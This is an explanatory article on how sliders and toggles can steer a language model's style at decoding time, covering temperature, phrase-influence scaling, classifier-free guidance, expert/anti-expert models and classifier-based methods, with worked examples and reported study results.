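# Sliders and Toggles for Language Model Style: How Decoding-Time Steering Works and How Much Control It Gives

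## How a language model picks each word, and where a user's setting can act

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives every possible next word a probability. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most people who want a particular style from an assistant type a request for it, such as "more formal", "shorter" or "less chirpy". Some newer interfaces also offer sliders and toggles, each meant to increase or reduce one property of the text, called an attribute.

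One way to make a slider change a model's text is to adjust the next-word probabilities while the model is writing, which is called decoding-time steering. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Malleable Prompting that works this way. The user marks a phrase in a prompt, such as "funny", and the system turns it into a slider whose value sets how strongly the phrase influences each word of the answer. How much control this can give depends on how the model picks each word.

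### From the text so far to the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a whole word or a piece of one. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. To get each new token, the software runs the network once over all the text so far, including the user's prompt. This run, called a forward pass, produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The difference between two tokens' logits matters, because a single logit means little by itself.

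The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. For a token v with logit u(v):

p(v) = exp(u(v)) / Σ exp(u(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the opening "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Exponentiating the logits gives 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.5. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

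The last step is to choose one token, which is called decoding. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting prose is generic and often repetitive. The usual practice is sampling, in which the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about eight. The software then adds the token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. A 300-word email takes several hundred of these rounds. A style setting that adjusts the probabilities must therefore be applied again in every round, and any word it lets through early becomes part of the text that all later probabilities depend on.

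### Temperature

Plain sampling has a weakness. The vocabulary contains a great many odd tokens, each very improbable, but together they take up enough of the probability to produce strange sentences fairly often. The most common remedy is temperature, which is probably also the first slider on token probabilities that most developers meet. The software divides every logit by a number τ before applying the softmax:

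p = softmax(u / τ)

At τ = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the differences between logits grow and the leading token gains; above 1 they shrink and the probabilities even out. For the four words in the textbook example, Jurafsky and Martin give these values:

| Next token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
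| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent form, in which each probability is raised to the power 1/τ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Raising positive numbers to the same positive power never changes their order, so "all" stays ahead of "the" at every setting, and only the size of the lead changes. At τ = 0.1 "all" is about twenty times as likely as "the", and at τ = 10 the two are almost equally likely.

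This is also why temperature changes randomness and not tone. The formula uses a token's score but not its meaning. Suppose a letter could open with "Dear" or "Hey". In a job application, "Dear" probably has the higher score, so lowering the temperature makes the formal opening more likely. In a note to a close friend, "Hey" probably has the higher score, so the same change makes the informal opening more likely.

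Consistent with the algebra, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on style in English or Czech. The researchers gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts, had them continue, and compared the results with the human continuations. They scored every text on dimensions of register, such as narrative versus non-narrative discourse, which a standard method in corpus linguistics derives from dozens of grammatical features. In Czech, some models at zero temperature did repeat a single sentence or paragraph indefinitely. Register is not quite what a user means by tone, and for most models the comparison covered only temperatures 0 and 1. Still, if temperature moved tone in any consistent direction, these measurements should have shown some trace of it.

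A tone control has to treat tokens differently according to what they are. Suppose a control added 1 to the logit of "your" in the textbook example and left the other three unchanged. The probability of "your" would rise from 0.15 to 0.32 and overtake "the", which would fall to 0.26. No temperature setting produces that order. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to work out, in every round, which tokens should get the bonus and how large it should be.

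### Where a preference can act

Adding to a logit is one of several ways to apply a preference to a text. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts steering methods by whether they act on the prompt, the model's training, its internal activations, or the logits. Another option is to generate several complete drafts and choose among them.

The prompt is the easiest place for a setting to act, since it needs only words and works with any model. However, its influence is indirect, because the request is just more text for the forward pass. An and colleagues point out that a model may appear to follow an instruction while its output lacks the requested property. An interface can offer a slider that writes a line such as "formality: 2/7" into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method against this approach, which is called prompt-based scaling.

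Training changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that stay fixed while it generates text. This can give strong and stable control, but it takes labelled data and computing time, and the result applies to only one model.

Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes between the input text and the logits. Activation steering adds a direction to them, which researchers typically obtain by comparing the activations for opposite kinds of text, such as polite and rude. The method leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals, a direction prepared beforehand and a choice of the layer at which to add it. An and colleagues warn that tampering with internal states can damage fluency or reasoning.

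A method that acts on the token scores, or logits, changes them after the forward pass and before the software draws a token. It needs access to the scores in every round and a signal for which ones to raise and which to lower.

Choosing among finished drafts requires a way to score them and extra computation to generate drafts that will be discarded. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tried this with up to 128 drafts per request from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. More drafts brought the best one closer to the request, but slowly, so the model could evidently produce good drafts but rarely did. The median error was 0.404 with four drafts, and each doubling of the number of drafts cut the error by at most 0.031.

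Decoding-time steering means changing the next-token distribution during generation without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues chose it because their users could turn any phrase into a slider, and nobody can prepare training data or a steering direction in advance for a phrase a user has just typed.

Activation steering changes the same probabilities indirectly, by altering the model's internal states. Studies of it supply much of the evidence on how people use style sliders. Their findings about people's preferences and habits should apply reasonably well to decoding-time controls, because users see a slider and a changed text either way. Their measurements of precision apply less well, because precision depends on the mechanism.

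Access to the scores is a practical obstacle. Zhang and colleagues ran their method on Qwen3-8B, an open model they could host themselves. The leading commercial models have been losing even the older controls. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and any request for token log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. For style, the guide suggests wording for the prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature, along with top-p and top-k, two settings that restrict sampling to the more probable tokens. Outside developers cannot adjust individual token scores on these models, though the companies themselves presumably could.

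### What the controls are meant to fix

Typing "more formal" is easy, so a slider is justified only if it helps with something that typing does badly. In the 1980s, the design researcher Donald Norman described two such failures between people and machines, which he called gulfs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines the gulf of execution as users' trouble working out how to do what they want, and the gulf of evaluation as their inability to interpret the system's output.

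Zhang and colleagues find both gulfs in ordinary prompting. In the gulf of execution, the difficulty is mostly in specifying degree. Language has very few words for how concise a text should be, so people ask for "a bit shorter" or "not that short" and try again. One participant in their study, who wanted to cut a text by about half using typed prompts, said, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%." The participant could only add more adverbs to try to move it back. Eleven of the twelve participants described similar difficulty. The sample is small, but all twelve used language models for writing every day, so inexperience is unlikely to be the explanation.

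Evaluation gets harder over a conversation. By the sixth draft, a user has made several requests across several messages, and each draft differs from the last in dozens of places. It is hard to tell which request caused which difference, so the user struggles to decide what to ask for next. Malleable Prompting addresses each gulf with a separate feature. A slider lets the user set a degree by position instead of describing it with an adverb, and attribution highlights mark the words in the output that a given control made more or less likely.

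Subramonyam and colleagues argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) that people who prompt a language model must first imagine what it could produce, a difficulty that neither of Norman's terms quite covers. They divide it into not knowing what the model can do, not knowing how to phrase the request, and not knowing what to expect or how to judge the result. A slider labelled "formality" helps a good deal with phrasing but much less with expectations, because a position on a scale doesn't show the user what the resulting paragraph will be like.

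### Three questions to keep apart

Testing a control means checking whether the text changes when the slider moves, whether it changes by the right amount, and whether only the requested attribute changes.

A user might want an email to be somewhat more formal but no longer. On scales from 0 to 1, like those Chang and colleagues use in their tests, the user asks for formality to rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and length to stay at 0.5. The new draft scores 0.5 for formality and 0.7 for length. Formality rose by only two-thirds of the requested amount, which is a fault of calibration, the match between the change a user asks for and the change in the text. The added length is a side effect. A test that checked only whether the draft became more formal would count this as a success.

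Chang and colleagues found that larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but a large share of the change still fell on attributes that nobody had asked about. Llama 3.1 8B returned the source text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 rewriting requests, which avoided side effects but also made none of the requested change.

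## Scaling a phrase's influence on every next token

Software can work out which tokens a tone control should favour, and by how much, by running the language model twice for each next token, once with a phrase describing the tone and once without. In an email, the phrase "be formal" makes "Dear" a more probable opening and "Hey" a less probable one. The software can measure these changes and then enlarge or shrink them.

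*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to adjust how much an answer takes account of a fact about the user, such as "I am a toddler". Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to style preferences in Malleable Prompting.

### The influence score

Take the request "Write a formal email to my boss asking for a one-week extension". Malleable Prompting splits it into a task, "Write an email to my boss asking for a one-week extension", and a directive, "Be formal". Each round of generation then has four steps:

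1. The model runs on the task and the text so far, which gives every token v a probability p0(v).
2. The model runs on the task, the directive and the same text so far, which gives every token a second probability, pa(v).
3. The software subtracts the logarithms to get the influence score, F(v) = log pa(v) − log p0(v).
4. The software multiplies F by the steering strength λ, which the slider sets, and adds the result to log p0. The softmax turns these new scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token and appends it to the text in both runs.

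F is positive for tokens that the phrase makes more likely, negative for tokens it makes less likely, and zero for tokens it doesn't affect. The software recomputes F in every round. Once an email has begun "Dear Ms Alvarez", formal wording probably becomes more likely even in the run without the phrase, so the phrase may have less influence later in the email than at its opening.

He and colleagues subtract logits instead of log-probabilities. This gives the same result because, within one forward pass, the two differ by the same constant for every token, and the softmax cancels that constant.

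### From λ to probabilities

Written out, the fourth step is

log p(v) = log p0(v) + λF(v) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Replacing F by its definition and collecting terms gives (1 − λ) log p0(v) + λ log pa(v), and removing the logarithms gives

p(v) ∝ p0(v)^(1−λ) · pa(v)^λ.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula takes a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. At λ = 0 the second factor disappears and the phrase has no effect. At λ = 1 the first factor disappears, leaving ordinary prompting with the phrase included.

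Suppose an email can open with only three words. Without the phrase, "Hello" has a probability of 0.60, "Dear" 0.30 and "Hey" 0.10. With it, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. At λ = 2, each word's probability with the phrase is squared, then divided by its probability without it. The resulting values are 0.15 for "Hello", 1.41 for "Dear" and 0.025 for "Hey". Dividing by their sum, 1.58, gives "Dear" a probability of 0.89.

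| Next token | F | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.69 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Dear | +0.77 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Hey | −0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The columns for λ = 2 and λ = 3 are extrapolations. The phrase raised the probability of "Dear" from 0.30 to 0.65, and the formula continues in the same direction, beyond the phrase's own effect. An ordinary weighted average could not do this, because at λ = 3 it would give "Dear" a probability of 1.35 and "Hello" a probability of −0.30. The geometric form always yields valid probabilities.

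Malleable Prompting's slider runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. Equal steps on it are equal steps in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For any two tokens v and w,

log [p(v)/p(w)] = log [p0(v)/p0(w)] + λ[F(v) − F(w)].

Each half step therefore multiplies the odds of "Dear" against "Hello" by about 2.08. The probability of "Dear" rises unevenly because it cannot exceed 1. The first two half steps add 17 and 18 percentage points, and the last two add 5 and 3, so a user who drags the slider from 2 to 3 will see almost no difference in this word. Other words in the email may still change, but the effect on whole texts also levels off, at about λ = 3.33 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their slider ends at 3 for this reason.

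He et al. use a different scale, where −1 means no influence and 0 means ordinary prompting. Adding 1 converts their values to Malleable Prompting's scale. All later values of λ are on that scale.

### What high settings do to a text

Zhang and colleagues give sample outputs for a post announcing a campus sustainability event, with "enthusiastic" as the attribute. At λ = 0 the post opens "Join us for Campus Sustainability Day on April 22nd", followed by a full stop, which becomes an exclamation mark at λ = 1. At λ = 2 the post opens "Get ready to make a difference", and at λ = 3 it invites readers to "show our love for a greener future". Every version mentions the date and the workshops.

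Amplification can also make improbable tokens in a real vocabulary more likely, a risk that three-word examples don't show. Suppose one more token had a probability of one in a million without the phrase and one in ten thousand with it. Ordinary prompting would almost never produce it, but its F is large because the phrase makes it a hundred times more likely. In the email example, it would appear about six times in a thousand at λ = 2 and about one time in four at λ = 3. The token might be the flamboyant word the user wanted or a meaningless fragment.

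Some of He and colleagues' outputs became incoherent in this way. At λ = 7 an answer about chip design ran words together, as in "yourselfoot", and at 7.5 a film summary switched to Russian. They suggest keeping λ between −3 and 5 as a rule of thumb. *DIAL* (2026), which trains a small add-on to imitate the formula in a single run, sets a much lower limit of 2, because coherence declined beyond that value. The top third of Malleable Prompting's slider lies above that limit. The studies used different models, and He and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes improbable tokens rarer. The safe range therefore probably has to be found for each model and sampling setting.

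The formula also describes single tokens better than whole texts. He et al. write the same mixture for complete answers, but it does not carry over exactly, because the software rescales the probabilities to sum to one in each round. The size of that correction depends on the words already chosen, so it does not cancel out across the text. *Cola2* (2026), which applies a similar formula to a diffusion-based text generator, notes that the formula does not guarantee such a mixture for the complete output. The method makes "Dear" more likely because of the word's own link to the phrase, regardless of which sentences are likely to follow it.

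### An idea from image generation

The formula came from image generators, where it is called classifier-free guidance and makes a picture follow its caption more closely. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models, with γ in place of λ.

The derivation starts with a text w that should be plausible and fit a prompt c. It multiplies the text's probability, P(w), by P(c|w)^γ, where P(c|w) is the probability that the prompt was c given the text. By Bayes' rule, P(c|w) is proportional to P(w|c)/P(w), so the product is proportional to P(w|c)^γ / P(w)^(γ−1), which is the geometric mixture again. Earlier image systems trained a separate classifier to estimate P(c|w). This method uses two runs of the same model instead, which is why it is called "classifier-free".

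Suppose a reader thinks the writer of the email is equally likely to have been told to be formal or not. Seeing "Dear" should raise the reader's probability that the writer was told to be formal to 68%, and seeing "Hello" should lower it to 33%. F is the logarithm of the evidence that each word provides, so λ can also be read as the number of times to count that evidence (twice for λ = 2).

Sanchez and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by this difference at each step as the model continued "The dragon flew over Paris, France". Tokens such as "dragons", "Cathedral" and "skyline" ranked near the top, and "Queensland", "1913" and "hostages" near the bottom, so the ranking reflects meaning. Guidance also concentrates the probabilities, much as a low temperature does. In their measurements, the average entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, fell from 5.4 to 4.7. But guidance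 also changed the order of the leading tokens, which temperature never does.

A test with human voters paired 25 style instructions, such as one asking for a sad response, with 46 user requests. In 1,740 trials, GPT4All-J, a small chat model of the time, answered a pair both with and without guidance, at a strength drawn at random from 1 to 6. Seventy-one people cast 611 votes. Guidance worked best at a strength of 3, where voters preferred the guided answer 75% of the time for following the style instruction. They preferred it 52% of the time for relevance to the user's request, so the stronger style did not make answers less relevant. Relevance declined only at strengths of 4 and above. These results are encouraging for a style control, though chat models of that generation often ignored such instructions, which left plenty of room for improvement.

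Amplification began to hurt performance at lower strengths on tasks with a right answer than on other tasks. On a set of Python programming problems, a small code model solved 11.0% at a strength of 1, 11.8% at 1.1 and 8.6% at 2. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems also fell at high strengths.

Other researchers reached the same formula at about the same time. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) contrasts the scores from a plain prompt with those from the same prompt plus a prefix. On toxicity, gender bias and sentiment, it beat both prompting and a method that needs an auxiliary model, by a relative margin of at least 12% on the paper's main measures. He and colleagues do not cite Sanchez and colleagues. They name contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's scores from a stronger one's, as the method most closely related to theirs.

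Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, proved that the mixture minimises (1 − λ) times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from p0 plus λ times its divergence from pa. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When λ is between 0 and 1, the result is a compromise between p0 and pa. When λ is above 1, the first weight is negative, so moving further from the model's unprompted behaviour lowers the sum. One of their examples is equivalent to λ = 2 with a formal prompt. The model's answer to a question about pandas changed from "Pandas are fascinating creatures" to a sentence that gives the giant panda's Latin name.

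*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that language-model systems have not widely adopted the technique. One likely reason is that it requires an extra forward pass for every token.

### Several attributes at once

With several sliders, the software computes one influence score per attribute and adds them all:

log p(v) = log p_base(v) + λ1·F1(v) + λ2·F2(v) + … + constant.

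Malleable Prompting computes p_base from the prompt after the software inserts any menu choices or counts, such as "three paragraphs", as plain text. Each F still compares the task alone with the task plus one phrase.

Suppose the email's writer also wants to be friendly, and that the phrase "be friendly" alone would give "Hello" a probability of 0.55, "Dear" 0.20 and "Hey" 0.25. With both sliders at 1, "Dear" leads with 0.52, followed by "Hello" at 0.33 and "Hey" at 0.15. Raising friendliness to 2 while keeping formality at 1 makes the opening less formal, with "Hey" now most likely at 0.37, followed by "Dear" at 0.34 and "Hello" at 0.30.

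Adding the two influences also leaves out any interaction between the phrases, because the model is never given both together. Setting both sliders to 1 is therefore not quite the same as asking for a formal and friendly email.

Two phrases at the same setting can also differ in influence. He and colleagues asked a model for a place to visit in Tokyo, adding the phrases "I am hungry" and "I am feeling adventurous". With both set to 1, the answer was about restaurants. With the adventurous phrase raised to 2 and the hungry one still at 1, the model began by praising the user's attitude and then recommended a fish market. They call the difficulty of combining phrases the main limitation of their method.

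### Below zero

A negative λ reverses the phrase's influence, so the tokens it favoured become less likely than they would be without it. Reversing a formal phrase does not necessarily make the output casual, though. In the email example, λ = −1 gives "Hello" 0.78, "Hey" 0.13 and "Dear" 0.09. The casual "Hey" gains only a little because the phrase had halved the probabilities of both "Hello" and "Hey". Reversing it raises both by the same factor, so "Hello" remains six times as likely as "Hey".

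The same thing happened in longer answers. To see whether the model would write for an expert, He and colleagues had it explain Newton's second law with the phrase "I am weak in STEM" at λ = −2. It produced an ordinary textbook explanation. They suggest that a phrase like this has many opposites, including being average at science or good at art, and that reversing it produces some blend of them. Zhang and colleagues left negative values off their slider because users would find them hard to interpret.

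Naming the opposite style is more reliable. Sanchez and colleagues replace the run without the phrase with one that uses a "negative prompt", a description of what to move away from, so the direction is the difference between "be casual" and "be formal". To estimate λ from a finished text, He and colleagues use similar pairs, because a single phrase also makes words about its subject more likely. For example, "I am of low STEM proficiency" makes every science word more likely. Subtracting the scores for high proficiency removes most of that effect and leaves the difference in level.

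### Tests of Context Steering

He and colleagues tested whether people notice changes in λ. They paired films with unrelated tastes, such as Blade Runner 2049 with "I enjoy comedy movies", and had Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, describe each film at λ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The 14 pairs gave 70 texts. Fifteen people rated each text from 1 (not personalised) to 5 (personalised). They saw the five versions for each pair together, in random order and without the λ values.

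Ratings rose with λ, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean that a higher setting always brought a higher rating). Some of this correlation must come from the step from 0 to 1, which adds the preference to the prompt, and the single figure does not separate that effect from the effect of amplification. Raters were also told to ignore factual accuracy, although raising λ could change the content as well as the tone. At λ = 4, the description of Blade Runner 2049 included "humorous exchanges between the Replicants", the film's androids, which is a doubtful claim about a sombre film.

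Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell less, by at most 4.6% at λ = 4. Stereotypes were a more serious problem. Given the phrase "I am a black person interested in science", the model explained Newton's second law normally at λ = 0, but at λ = 4 it used the example of a police officer trying to stop the reader. Raising λ amplifies such stereotypes because it multiplies all of F, which contains everything the model associates with a phrase.

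Reducing a phrase's influence can also be useful. In a task of rewriting a tweet in its author's style, the "phrase" was a list of the author's earlier tweets, many of them irrelevant. Word overlap with the real tweet was 0.40 without the list and 0.39 with it at full strength, but 0.42 at λ = 0.5. The gain is small, but ordinary prompting can only leave the list out or include it in full.

### Results on newer models

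*DIAL* tests the plain formula on six open models, most released between 2024 and 2026. One test used 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as answering in the JSON data format. The figures are the percentage of answers that obeyed every instruction.

| Model | No instruction | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.6 | 21.4 | 72.5 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
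| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 | 30.5 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 21.3 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 75.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.0 | 19.0 | 64.1 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 9.8 | 50.1 | 83.7 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.5 | 14.0 | 54.5 | 64.7 | 67.1 |

Amplification still helps most of these models, especially those for which ordinary prompting worked worst. Ministral-8B gained almost 13 points when λ rose from 1 to 2, while LFM2.5-1.2B, which complied best at the start, lost between 2 and 3. A separate test scored how well models worked a given concept into an answer while staying fluent and on task. Gemma-2-9B scored 1.115 out of 2 at λ = 2, against 1.060 for ordinary prompting.

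The results at λ = 0.5 are less encouraging for a slider. On Gemma-2-9B, half strength produced less than a fifth of the improvement seen at full strength. This is partly because of the scoring, since an answer that is half in JSON counts as a failure. But when language models rated how strongly answers expressed a persona, such as a humorous one, the scores also rose less evenly with the plain formula than with DIAL's trained add-on.

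## Other signals that can raise or lower token scores

The formula for scaling a phrase is one case of a more general rule:

log p(v) = log p0(v) + λ·s(v) + constant.

The score s(v) can be any number that measures how well token v suits the attribute. Malleable Prompting uses the influence score F, which requires a second run of the model for every token. Researchers have also taken s(v) from word counts, small specialised models, classifiers and models of people's preferences. The choice determines how much work it takes to build a slider, how much computation each token needs, and how the text changes when the slider moves.

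### Word counts

The signal that takes the least computation is a table of token scores prepared once. In their method, SWAI, An and colleagues build this table from labeled texts, such as requests that readers rated polite, neutral or impolite. For each token, the software divides the odds of finding it in polite requests by the odds of finding it in all the others, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose "please" accounts for 200 of 100,000 tokens in the polite requests and 100 of 200,000 elsewhere. Its odds are about four times as high in the polite requests, so the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39.

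A rare token can reach the same ratio by chance. SWAI therefore divides the logarithm by its standard error, here the square root of 1/200 + 1/100, which gives "please" a score of 11.3. A token that occurred twice in the polite requests and once elsewhere would score only 1.1. (The method also adds small smoothing counts, which this example leaves out.)

The real tables look sensible. "Thanks", "help" and "please" score high for politeness, and "why" scores high for impoliteness. For reading level, the researchers used news articles in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. The full stop has one of the highest elementary scores, presumably because simple texts have short sentences. The comma scores high for the advanced level. The intermediate level has very few distinctive words. Its top token, "However", scores only 3.0, compared with 13.7 for "people" at the elementary level.

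In each round of generation, SWAI takes the 100 tokens with the highest logits, ranks them by their scores in the table, and adds a constant bonus δ to the logits of the top 50. At the default δ of 1.5, the odds of a favoured token against an unfavoured one rise by a factor of about 4.5. Because only these 100 tokens can receive the bonus, SWAI avoids promoting the very improbable fragments that can appear when F is amplified. But all 50 tokens get the same bonus, so a word weakly linked to politeness can get as large a boost as "Thanks". On the politeness data, 28–36% of the favoured tokens were not in the table.

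When Llama 3.1 8B generated the texts, a judge model (GPT-4o) identified the intended reading level in 84.5% of those produced with SWAI, compared with 37.1% for prompting. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, fell from 12.0 to 8.9, which usually indicates more fluent text. For politeness, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 77.2%, but perplexity also rose, from 18.6 to 25.9.

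A slider would set δ, but raising δ doesn't always improve control. Reading-level accuracy was 64.7% at δ = 1.0, peaked at 84.5% at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues explain that a large bonus overrides the context and makes the text less coherent. A user who moved the slider past the peak would therefore get text that matched the requested reading level less often. The 84.5% probably overstates accuracy slightly, because it is the best of four settings on the same test.

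A bigger weakness is that the comparison with prompting used base models, which, unlike chat models, have not been trained to follow instructions. With three reading levels, guessing would give about 33%, so the prompt had almost no effect. A chat model would very likely do much better, so the gap is weak evidence that such a slider would beat typing a request to an assistant.

The table seems to work. When the researchers shuffled its scores among the tokens and changed nothing else, reading-level accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points. Three human raters recognised the intended level in 78% of the elementary texts, 63% of the intermediate ones and 73% of the advanced ones. But text at the right reading level can still have content that doesn't make sense. One elementary text about the Amazon said there are other rainforests "in other parts of Africa".

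### Two specialised models

A word table gives a token the same score in every sentence, whereas a language model can score it in context. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained one small model, the expert, on text with the desired attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite attribute. Their signal is the difference between the two models' scores:

s(v) = log p_expert(v) − log p_anti-expert(v).

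DExperts gives the example of the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic comments favours "her" over "his" as the next word, so subtracting its scores from the main model's makes "her" less likely. Neither word is toxic by itself, so a fixed table of word scores would probably miss the difference.

Subtraction also removes much of what the two models have in common. The sentiment models in *DExperts* were trained on film reviews, and the positive one, used alone, tended to steer every text towards films. Because both models favour film vocabulary, subtracting one model's scores from the other's largely cancels that preference and leaves the difference in sentiment.

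Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, with λ values from −3.4 to 3.4. Without steering, half of its continuations of neutral openings were positive. At λ = 3.2, 94% were positive, but perplexity rose from 29 to 46. They found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and fluency, and suggested that a user could choose the setting for uses ranging from friendly chatbots to aggressively positive marketing. This is close to a style slider, though an automatic classifier measured the sentiment.

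Both models are needed. On openings that normally led to negative text, the full method produced positive continuations 36% of the time, compared with 4% when only the negative anti-expert was used. As with the reversed formal phrase, moving away from one style does not reliably lead to its opposite.

In a small rewriting trial, "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant". The new sentence is more positive, but it loses the complaint. A sentiment slider can hardly avoid this, because sentiment depends partly on content.

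Preparing to steer away from toxicity took about three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments, and this reduced toxicity about as much as the best earlier method. Generating each token then requires two extra runs of a small model. The method needs only the main model's scores, and in 2021 OpenAI's interface still returned enough of them for Liu and colleagues to steer a version of GPT-3.

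A newer model can fill both roles without any training. In *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B three times per token, once normally, once with a prompt to be respectful and once with a prompt to be hostile. The difference between the two prompted runs was the signal. Trache matched the prompts to the kind of toxicity each user seemed to mind most, such as insults or threats, based on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers.

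The test compared automatic toxicity scores for each new answer with those for an answer the user had accepted. Compared with no steering, the average distance between them was 12.65% smaller at λ = 2.2 but 8.65% larger at λ = 0.25. Trache suggests that a weak signal cannot overcome the model's usual preferences, but that would explain a lack of change, not a larger distance. Results varied a lot between samples of prompts, so chance may be partly responsible. If the pattern is real, the first steps of a slider would move the text in the wrong direction.

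### Classifiers

A classifier estimates the probability that a text has an attribute. Following Bayes' rule, the software can multiply each token's ordinary probability by the classifier's estimate for the text with that token added. In the general formula, s(v) is the logarithm of that estimate. A λ of 1 gives Bayes' rule exactly, and a higher λ gives the classifier more influence.

In the earlier email example, "Dear" implied a 68% chance of a formal instruction, while "Hello" or "Hey" implied 33%. Using these figures as the classifier's estimates raises the probability of "Dear" from 0.30 to 0.47 at λ = 1 and 0.64 at λ = 2. Scaling the phrase gave 0.65 and 0.89. The classifier has a weaker effect because its estimates cannot exceed 100%. Once it is almost certain that an email is formal, every candidate gets nearly the same score and steering has little effect. This may keep a long email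 from becoming absurdly formal, but it also limits the effect of the slider's highest settings.

Computing time is a more serious problem, because an ordinary classifier would have to run separately on every token in the vocabulary. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) solved this with a small language model that can write under either of two labels, such as "positive" and "negative". One run under each label gives two probabilities for every possible next token, and Bayes' rule turns each pair into a classification. Generation slowed from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 seconds for an earlier method that used a classifier to adjust the model's internal states. After training on four topics, GeDi could also steer towards new topics from a keyword alone, which is unusual for a classifier.

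Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, instead limited the classifier to the 200 most probable tokens. They also changed its task to estimating, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have the attribute. This is hard because the same opening can lead to very different endings. To train the classifier on formality, they labeled every opening of a formal text as formal, however short.

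This helps with attributes that depend on later words. In one test, the model had to write the second line of a Shakespeare couplet so that it kept the metre, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a predictor for each requirement and added the logarithms of their estimates. The method succeeded 44% of the time, against 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task and 0% without steering. In one line the model wrote "pretty" first, which put the rhyming word "clear" on the tenth syllable. A slider would need a constant that multiplies the predictors' output to adjust the strength. Yang and Klein mention this option but chose not to use it because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

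A newer method, *CLIPer* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses a small classifier that scores the whole vocabulary in a single run. The classifier was trained for six attributes: elementary level, PhD level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh. CLIPer combines attributes by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the attributes are independent. Automatic judges preferred its answers to those from prompting in 53% of comparisons with one attribute and 50% with two. Six doctoral students preferred its answers in 65% of comparisons on 50 questions that called for elementary, playful and concise answers.

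These gains are small, and the strength setting seems to have only a modest effect. On the questions that Su and colleagues used for tuning, the average win rate against prompting stayed between 49% and 54% as they raised λ from 0.05 to 1.0, with no clear trend. On one of the two test sets, the win rate according to an automatic judge was 43% at 0.05, 54% at 0.5 and 48% at 1.0. The classifier has almost no influence at 0.05, so results fairly close to a tie at that setting suggest that the model's own prompt already contained the preference. Win rates don't measure intensity, so playful answers may have become more playful without winning more often. Still, the results give little sign that a user would notice a change in the slider setting.

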